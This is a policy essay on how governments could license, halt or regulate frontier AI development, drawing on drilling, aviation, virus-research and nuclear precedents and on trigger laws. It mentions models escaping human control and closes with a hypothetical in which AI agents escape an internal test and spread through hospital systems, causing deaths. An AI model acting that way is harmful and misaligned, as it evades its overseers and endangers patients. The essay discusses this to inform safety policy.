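The draft is fairly good evidence that a company's worries about its own treatment can shape the rules it proposes for everyone, even when its leaders take the dangers seriously. But the draft's critics don't have a complete answer to political abuse either. One compromise would let officials stop a model immediately, with the order lapsing after perhaps 14 days unless a court agreed to extend it. The government could then act in an emergency, and a company in Anthropic's position would get a hearing within two weeks.

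Licensing can also help established companies by keeping competitors out. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and critics suspected at the time that this was its motive. A high threshold would limit the problem, since a start-up that can't afford a frontier training run wouldn't need a license. Frequent checks on the verifiers would also help. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July FRONTIER Act included a yearly review of the verifiers' independence by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

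### Amodei's aviation model

In June, Amodei had made a stronger proposal than the one in the October draft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, drugs and airplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He would model the regulation of frontier models on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it.

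Under this plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if it posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

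Amodei says he didn't ask for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how the dangers would appear, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real problems. Anthropic supported disclosure laws first, to collect the evidence for better rules. This was reasonable, but it has an obvious drawback if Congress needs several years to respond to the evidence, and Amodei himself worries that the government is at least a year behind.

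The comparison with aircraft fails in two ways. Engineers know how to test a wing until it breaks, but nobody has a settled test for whether a model will try to escape human control. A frontier model can also endanger the public before its release, whereas an aircraft does not before it leaves the factory. Amodei's June proposal nevertheless let the government block only deployment, though he acknowledged that stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes. By November, he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well.

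### Why a licensing body could also halt development

Licensing requires a company to wait for officials' approval, whereas an ordinary safety law lets it go ahead unless they object. A licensing regulator can therefore halt whatever the licenses cover by no longer granting them, without a new statute or tracking down each offender. It would also have a register of developers, staff who understand the models, and penalties for going ahead without permission.

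How much a regulator could halt depends on what needs a license. If the regulator under the MONITOR Act refused every application, companies would stop releasing new models but could keep building them for internal use. If training required a license, the regulator could halt development too. The SAFE AI Act might also allow this, because CAISI could in principle set the permitted growth in capabilities at zero.

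Courts would limit such a step. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance, and halting the AI industry would surely qualify. A regulator that used a general approval power to refuse everyone would probably lose in court. The SAFE AI Act refers explicitly to growth in capabilities, which would give a regulator a better argument, though a judge might still read "bounds on the rate of growth" as requiring some growth. Legislators who want a regulator to be able to halt development should write that power explicitly into the statute.

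If a halt were imposed through licensing, a developer could resume work once its model met the standard. But if no company could meet the standard, officials would face heavy pressure to lower it.

In 2025, Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal evaluation program before deploying them. MIRI, which supports a halt, praised the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as "a domestic institutional foundation" for governing AI. People who think a halt would be disastrous have as much reason to be wary of licensing as supporters of a halt have to welcome it, even if they trust current officials, because a later administration would inherit the licensing power.

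### National institutes and the UN panel

International bodies have even less authority than CAISI. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, formed a network of national AI institutes. They share methods and run joint tests to check whether different institutes get the same result from the same model. This is useful because a treaty that depends on a capability threshold would fail if American and Japanese testers measured capability differently. But the network can't require a company to submit a model, and China was not a founding member.

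The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel in August 2025 to summarize the evidence on AI each year. Its reports are meant to inform policy without recommending any. The panel could help judge whether the Future of Life Institute's condition of "broad scientific consensus" has been met. Its members are scientists from many countries, so their view would carry more weight than a company's. But they would lack the confidential evidence that matters most unless companies or governments shared it. Declaring that the condition had been met would also come close to recommending a policy.

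### What an AI version of the IAEA would need

In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They imagined an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. The IAEA checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, but it can't restrict or shut down a nuclear program itself.

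An AI agency would need substitutes for several things that make nuclear inspections work:

| What the IAEA relies on | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Material that inspectors can measure and seal | Registered chips | Finished models are easy to copy and hide |
| A fixed danger level, such as 8 kg of plutonium | A limit on FLOP | The limit weakens as training methods improve |
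| A right to visit declared sites and, in many countries, others at short notice | Access to data centers and AI companies | Inspectors could learn trade or military secrets |
| Referral to the Security Council | The same | The United States and China can both veto action |
| Help with civilian nuclear technology for countries that cooperate | Chips, or access to powerful models | The leading countries already have both |

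The problems in the last two rows are the hardest to solve because no agency can force the United States or China to obey. An agency could only give each government reliable information about the other and leave them to act on it. MIRI's draft agreement, which gives both countries a veto, partly takes this approach. An agency with fewer powers could still provide some of the reassurance that a joint halt needs.

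A new international AI agency would also take time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. An AI agency could start faster by borrowing staff from the national institutes, but governments would still have to agree on what its inspectors may see, and Trump has rejected any international scheme.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries instead of companies by checking whether each national regulator enforces agreed minimum standards. Members would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold chips from them. Foreign inspectors would seldom need to see a company's secrets, because the national regulator would do the detailed inspections. The plan would do little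 about secret military projects, and it depends on each country having a regulator that can enforce the standards. The United States won't have one until Congress passes something like the December bills and pays for the staff.

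## Stopping and reforming in other industries, and in what order for AI

The United States has stopped other dangerous activities while it worked out how to regulate them better, and it has also rebuilt a regulator without stopping anything. Four cases show how stopping and reforming can fit together:

| | Deepwater drilling | Boeing 737 MAX | Enhanced viruses | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
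| What prompted action | A rig explosion in April 2010 that killed 11 people | Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 | Safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 | Complaints that one agency both promoted and policed the industry |
| Who ordered a stop | The Secretary of the Interior | Aviation regulators, starting with China's | The White House and the federal health department | Nobody |
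| What stopped | 33 rigs in the Gulf of Mexico | All 387 planes in service | Federal funding for 21 projects | Nothing |
| How long it lasted | Four and a half months | 20 months in the United States | Just over three years | |
| Main reform | Separate offices for leasing, revenue and safety | Tighter control over certification work done by manufacturers | Expert review before funding | Separate agencies for promotion and safety |

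### Deepwater drilling

Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, one agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and enforced the safety rules. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP and two contractors, but it also blamed the agency's conflicting duties and lack of expertise and money. Under several administrations, the agency had tried to make companies run a documented safety management system. Industry opposition delayed this requirement until September 2010, five months after the explosion.

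Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended drilling in more than 500 feet of water for six months from May 30. Companies that served the rigs sued, and in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Martin Feldman blocked the suspension on June 22. According to the law firm Jackson Walker (2016), Feldman thought the evidence would have supported new regulations, but called the government's findings "incident-specific and driven: Deepwater Horizon and BP only". On July 12, Salazar issued a new suspension based on the type of drilling equipment instead of water depth.

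An order to halt all AI development after an accident at one company could face the same objection. The government would have a better answer than Salazar had in May, because several AI companies had similar accidents in 2026, but it would have to collect evidence of them before going to court.

Salazar lifted the suspension on October 12, seven weeks early. The Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* cites new rules on well design, better equipment for containing a blowout, and the cleanup crews that became available once BP sealed its well. Each company had to show that it could get containment equipment quickly, and its chief executive had to certify that it complied with the rules. Business leaders had also been pressing for an end to the ban, as Hoch (2010) reported in *Ban Lifted on Deep Water Oil Drilling*.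 The environmental group NRDC called the decision premature in *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) because nobody had yet established the cause of the disaster. The commission didn't report until January 2011.

In practice, much of the drilling stop continued after the order ended. AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, noted that officials had still not approved a new deepwater permit by February 2011 and that companies were moving rigs abroad. Some companies called the new rules a "de facto moratorium", according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. The government estimated that the suspension temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, promoted an estimate of 19,536 in *New Study* (2010).

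Salazar moved revenue collection to a separate office in 2010, and the following year divided the rest of the agency into one bureau for leasing and another for safety. The commission thought this was an improvement but that it didn't protect safety officials enough from pressure to increase production. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) found considerable progress since the spill, and credited compulsory safety management systems, stricter rules for controlling wells and more sharing of data. But it found too little data to measure the risk of another catastrophe, and no clear trend in the figures for fires and leaks.

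On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum put leasing and safety back into one bureau. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* attributes the disaster mainly to the companies' operational failures rather than the old agency's structure, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's findings. Democrats and environmentalists objected to the merger (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The revenue office stays separate and the safety rules remain in force. Burgum could reunite the bureaus by order, without Congress, because an earlier secretary had separated them by order.

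After a worse accident, the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion that killed 167 workers, Britain let drilling continue, examined the most dangerous sites and wrote new regulations in the early 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010). Britain therefore reformed thoroughly without a general stop, though it took several years.

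### The Boeing 737 MAX

In both 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS responded to a wrong reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. A US House committee's final report in 2020 blamed Boeing for bad assumptions about how pilots would react, for putting its schedule first, and for withholding information. It also criticized the FAA, which had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers.

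China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash. The FAA, which had certified the plane, waited two more days, by which time most other countries had acted. An agency may be slow to admit that it was wrong to approve something, which is a reason to give more than one body the power to stop a dangerous AI model.

The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had rewritten the software to compare two sensors and limited how often it could push the nose down, and pilots had to train in simulators. Boeing estimated its costs at roughly $20 billion. Congress changed the certification law a month after the grounding ended. The FAA must now approve the individual Boeing employees who do certification work for it, and the law bars Boeing from putting pressure on them.

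The repair to MCAS seems to have worked, but it didn't solve Boeing's wider problems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers hadn't installed four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, and ineffective oversight by the FAA. After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 of these planes a month, in effect a slowdown, and didn't raise the limit until October 2025.

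### Research on enhanced viruses

In 2014, workers at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Nobody fell ill, but the lapses drew attention to experiments that made viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The government had no adequate system for deciding in advance which of these experiments were worth the risk.

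That October, the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. They could ask researchers with other funding to stop, but could not require it. The National Institutes of Health later said the pause had affected 21 projects, ten of which the agency had exempted.

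In January 2017, the White House announced that a department could end its pause once it had adopted a suitable review process. The health department adopted one in December and resumed funding. From then on, experts had to weigh the dangers and benefits of a proposed experiment before the department paid for it. Some scientists complained that the pause had delayed work on MERS, including the development of mice for testing treatments, but the harm from that delay is hard to measure.

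By early 2023, the department had sent only a handful of projects through the new process, and the Government Accountability Office found the standard for choosing them too vague. Officials had also decided that certain coronavirus experiments in Wuhan fell outside the earlier pause, a decision critics still dispute. The effect on safety is unknown. In May 2025, President Trump suspended funding for dangerous experiments of this kind again, pending another policy.

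### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics said it neglected safety, particularly the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core. In 1974, Congress gave the commission's research and promotion work to one new agency and its safety work to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress wanted more energy research after the oil crisis as well as better safety regulation. The country's roughly 50 reactors kept running during the reorganization.

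Most of the old commission's safety staff moved to the NRC and kept many of the commission's habits. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found traces of the old promotional attitude at the NRC and concluded that the agency, as it then was, couldn't ensure acceptable safety. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for most of a year and expanded its inspections, and the industry set up its own safety institute. Serious problems became much rarer over the next two decades, probably more because of the response to Three Mile Island than because of the 1974 split.

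The split itself did little harm, but the strict regulation that followed may have done a lot. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, argues that regulation made nuclear power too expensive, and that the resulting air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Slower growth in electricity demand and badly managed construction also held nuclear power back.

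### Lessons for AI

In drilling and aviation, officials ended the stop once they thought the immediate danger was dealt with, and completed the larger reforms afterward. This suggests that a halt won't automatically last until the institutions are ready. The virus pause lasted until its reform was done because the White House had made that the condition for restarting. But the reform took three years and produced a weak review process, so a good exit condition has to cover both whether the new institution exists and how well it works.

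Separating promotion from safety helped less than reformers had hoped, at least at first. The new nuclear agency kept much of the old one's staff and outlook, and a secretary merged the offshore bureaus again after 15 years. The new offshore rules outlasted the new structure. None of this shows that stopping made an industry safer overall, since nobody knows what would have happened without the stop.

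AI also differs from these industries in ways that mostly make a halt harder:

- **Rivals:** Oil rigs could leave the Gulf, but the oil stayed there until drilling resumed. Airbus gained orders from Boeing's troubles but couldn't build enough planes to replace the 737 MAX quickly. An AI company can take over a rival's customers within days and may use its own models to pull further ahead.
- **Harm:** Investigators could examine a wrecked plane or a failed well and test a repair. A faulty well also couldn't copy itself. By contrast, OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and a repair to a model's behavior is much harder to test.
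- **Legal power:** The Interior Department managed the seabed, the FAA could withdraw permission to fly, and the health department could simply stop paying. No American agency has a comparable power over AI training. Even the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models relied on export law and left training alone.

Virus research is the closest match to AI, because one mistake could harm the whole world and laboratories elsewhere could continue if one country stopped. But the federal government paid for much of that research, whereas private investors pay for most frontier AI.

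### Halting first

Supporters of halting first worry that regulation will arrive too late. The AI Futures Project, for example, would pause before negotiating. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would quickly impose limits on computing power and new liability rules, then build a licensing system. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he argues that large-scale regulation may take more time than is available. He also thinks it is dangerous to build a system before deciding whether it is safe, because the developer will have spent a fortune on it and will want to use it.

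His plan has four parts. Companies would report the computing power behind any model that took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Governments would ban any model above $10^{27}$ FLOP in total, and stop any AI system from running faster than $10^{20}$ FLOP a second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for harm even if they had taken care, and a judge could order them to stop. A company could escape the stricter liability by showing that its system was, for example, narrow or passive. An agency would license models in tiers, and the most powerful would need quantitative safety guarantees before development.

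The liability rules could start soon because they don't need detailed technical standards. But Aguirre's limit on total computing is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft agreement. Aguirre's limit probably wouldn't have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026, even though Keep the Future Human would also count the computing used to train any larger model that supplied data to a smaller one. Aguirre says governments should adjust the limits as needed, and they would have to lower this one a long way to halt frontier development now.

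Aguirre also expects a few large companies to be able to verify compliance, partly through security features already in their chips. This is optimistic if the chips' owners are hostile, since Ansari found no working prototype of a secure counter for a chip's operations. Until engineers build one, a halt would need human inspectors, and so would need at least some of the institutions that Aguirre would build later.

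### Building institutions first

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose nearly the opposite order. They think that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could arrive within ten years, but that nobody can yet predict its dangers well enough to write good detailed rules. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. They therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate competently later.

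The two use "radical" to mean that governments should spend almost any amount of money on this preparation. They argue that the stakes would justify a measure even if it had a 95 percent chance of being useless. Their list includes reports to government on frontier models, audits, stronger whistleblower protection, better security against theft, and a reserve corps of private-sector experts who could advise in an emergency. They also want Congress to leave state laws alone until it has settled on federal rules to replace them.

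They oppose a ban on frontier development and argue that it might not reduce the danger, because authoritarian countries would continue. They add that a treaty or a moratorium has no realistic chance soon, so even people who want one should support preparation. That is a good reason for supporters of a halt to back most of this list, but a weaker reason to postpone campaigning for a halt, since political support can change quickly after an accident.

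The main gap in the plan is the power to act. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents. That fear is reasonable given the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which Winter and Bullock think officials were abusing such powers. But a government that only collected information might understand a dangerous model very well and still need a new law to stop it. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed that officials may well use unsuitable powers if they have no better ones. Bullock (2026) restated the case for preparation soon afterward, in July.

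### How the option to halt could disappear

Preparing first works only if a halt is still possible when the preparation is finished. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why it might not be. The plan he has in mind is MIRI's, which limits large training runs and puts AI chips where inspectors can monitor them. It depends on a difference between training a model and running it:

1. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which governments can find.
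2. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, a cluster of only a few chips can run it. Governments then have to monitor far more places.
3. Nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy. The best downloadable models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many chips.
4. If the company releases the model or a thief takes it, stopping people from using it may become practically impossible.

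Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe or substantially help develop another model that could. A model that can automate AI research would therefore qualify. It could also keep improving training methods just by running on existing chips, which would weaken any limit on training.

Barnett describes 15 developments that would make a halt harder and classifies them by how easily governments could reverse them:

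| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI that need less training; the creation, release or independent spread of dangerous models |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; chip factories in more countries; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; conflict between major powers |
| Possible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak threats against violators |

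Most of the political obstacles could be reversed, unlike most of the technical ones. A government that refuses inspections this year could accept them after an election, but no later government can make researchers forget a better training method. Waiting for political agreement can therefore mean losing the technical conditions needed to enforce it.

There may also be no warning. Barnett says nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous development by itself. He therefore recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated, and steering small buyers toward rented computing power, none of which would halt AI development.

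Suppose there is a chance $h$ that the option to halt will disappear in the coming year unless governments prepare, and a chance $q$ that they will later want to use it. If a usable option would then be worth $V$, a year of successful preparation is worthwhile when its cost $c$ satisfies

$$c < h\,q\,V$$

If $h$ is 10 percent and $q$ is 30 percent, governments should be willing to spend up to 3 percent of $V$. These figures are invented, and Barnett doesn't estimate how fast the window is closing. But even people who think a halt will probably be unnecessary can accept this reasoning if $V$ is large, because tracking chips costs far less than stopping development.

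It is harder to argue this way for an immediate halt, since a halt also gives up the benefits of better models. Waiting also has advantages, because engineers might develop secure chip monitoring and another accident might persuade governments to cooperate. However, a government that registers every chip but lets training continue can still lose the option to halt if a company trains a dangerous model. Barnett assumes that existing models aren't dangerous in this sense, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's mid-July models suggest that this may not be true for much longer.

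### Setting triggers in advance

A legislature could decide now what would cause a halt later. Winter and Bullock call such rules if-then commitments and mention them as a way to keep regulation flexible. Stock exchanges already use them. If the main American share index falls 7 percent in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes. This works well because everyone can see the index and the rule says when trading resumes.

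An AI trigger would have to rely on less certain measurements. Suppose companies produce 30 new frontier models a year, and a test wrongly identifies 2 percent of harmless models as dangerous. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 45\%$$

If the trigger requires two independent laboratories to reach the same result, the chance falls to about 1 percent. But if each laboratory catches 90 percent of dangerous models, the two together will confirm only 81 percent. The laboratories might also share a blind spot, which would make both figures worse.

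Triggers can also become outdated. California's S.B. 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its strong R1 system. They would let an agency update such definitions. This would keep triggers current, but the agency could also weaken them under pressure, as Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause.

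Barnett also argues that a trigger should respond to early signs, such as how much AI is speeding up research. If it takes effect only after a finished model proves dangerous, that model will already exist.

### One incident under each order

Suppose that in January, AI agents escape from an internal test at an American AI company and spread through several hospitals' computer systems. The hospitals turn ambulances away for four days, and some patients die. The company had never released the model that runs the agents, and two American rivals are training similar models.

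If the United States halts first or builds institutions first, it starts with the powers it had in December 2026. Under the third order, Congress passed a trigger law the year before, which gives that order a head start.

| | Halt first | Institutions first | Triggers set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | The president asks all companies to stop training stronger models, and they agree | The company suspends its tests, while its rivals keep training | The company reports the incident, and government testers begin a review |
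| Month 2 | Congress makes the halt compulsory for six months | Congress debates a licensing bill | The testers confirm that the incident meets the trigger, and frontier training stops |
| Month 6 | A new agency has a director and a few dozen staff, but no standards | The bill passes, with emergency powers at once and the rest after 18 months | Outside evaluators check each company's repairs |
| Month 12 | Congress has either renewed the halt or let training resume | The agency is hiring and registering chips, but can't license models yet | Companies that passed have resumed, and the others remain closed |

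If the country halts first, the most dangerous moment is probably month 8, when the compulsory halt expires. By then, the company will have found and repaired the flaw in its test environment. Its rivals will say that the accident wasn't theirs, as the drilling companies did in 2010, and that China has closed most of the American lead. Members of Congress could easily decide that the problem is solved. Training would then resume under an agency that can't yet judge the new models. Congress could reduce this risk by making the halt last until the agency passes an outside review, but that might take years.

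Building institutions first could fail in the spring, if the shock wears off before Congress passes anything. If the bill passes, one of the rivals could still, before the agency is ready, finish a model that can do most AI research by itself. The agency would then gain control over large training runs when small clusters had become the bigger problem. Officials could use their emergency powers to stop the rival earlier, but they would need to know what it was training, and the reporting rules would still be months away.

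The trigger law could fail in the first week. The company's lawyers might argue that the deaths resulted from the hospitals' poor security, or that the incident doesn't count because it began in a test, an exemption that Lieu's kill switch bill also contains. If the testers accept either argument, AI development continues. If they reject both, the law still binds only American companies, and pressure to suspend it will grow each month that Chinese developers continue. Congress could write a much broader trigger to avoid these arguments, but then a minor accident might stop the whole industry, and legislators would probably repeal the law before a serious one happened.
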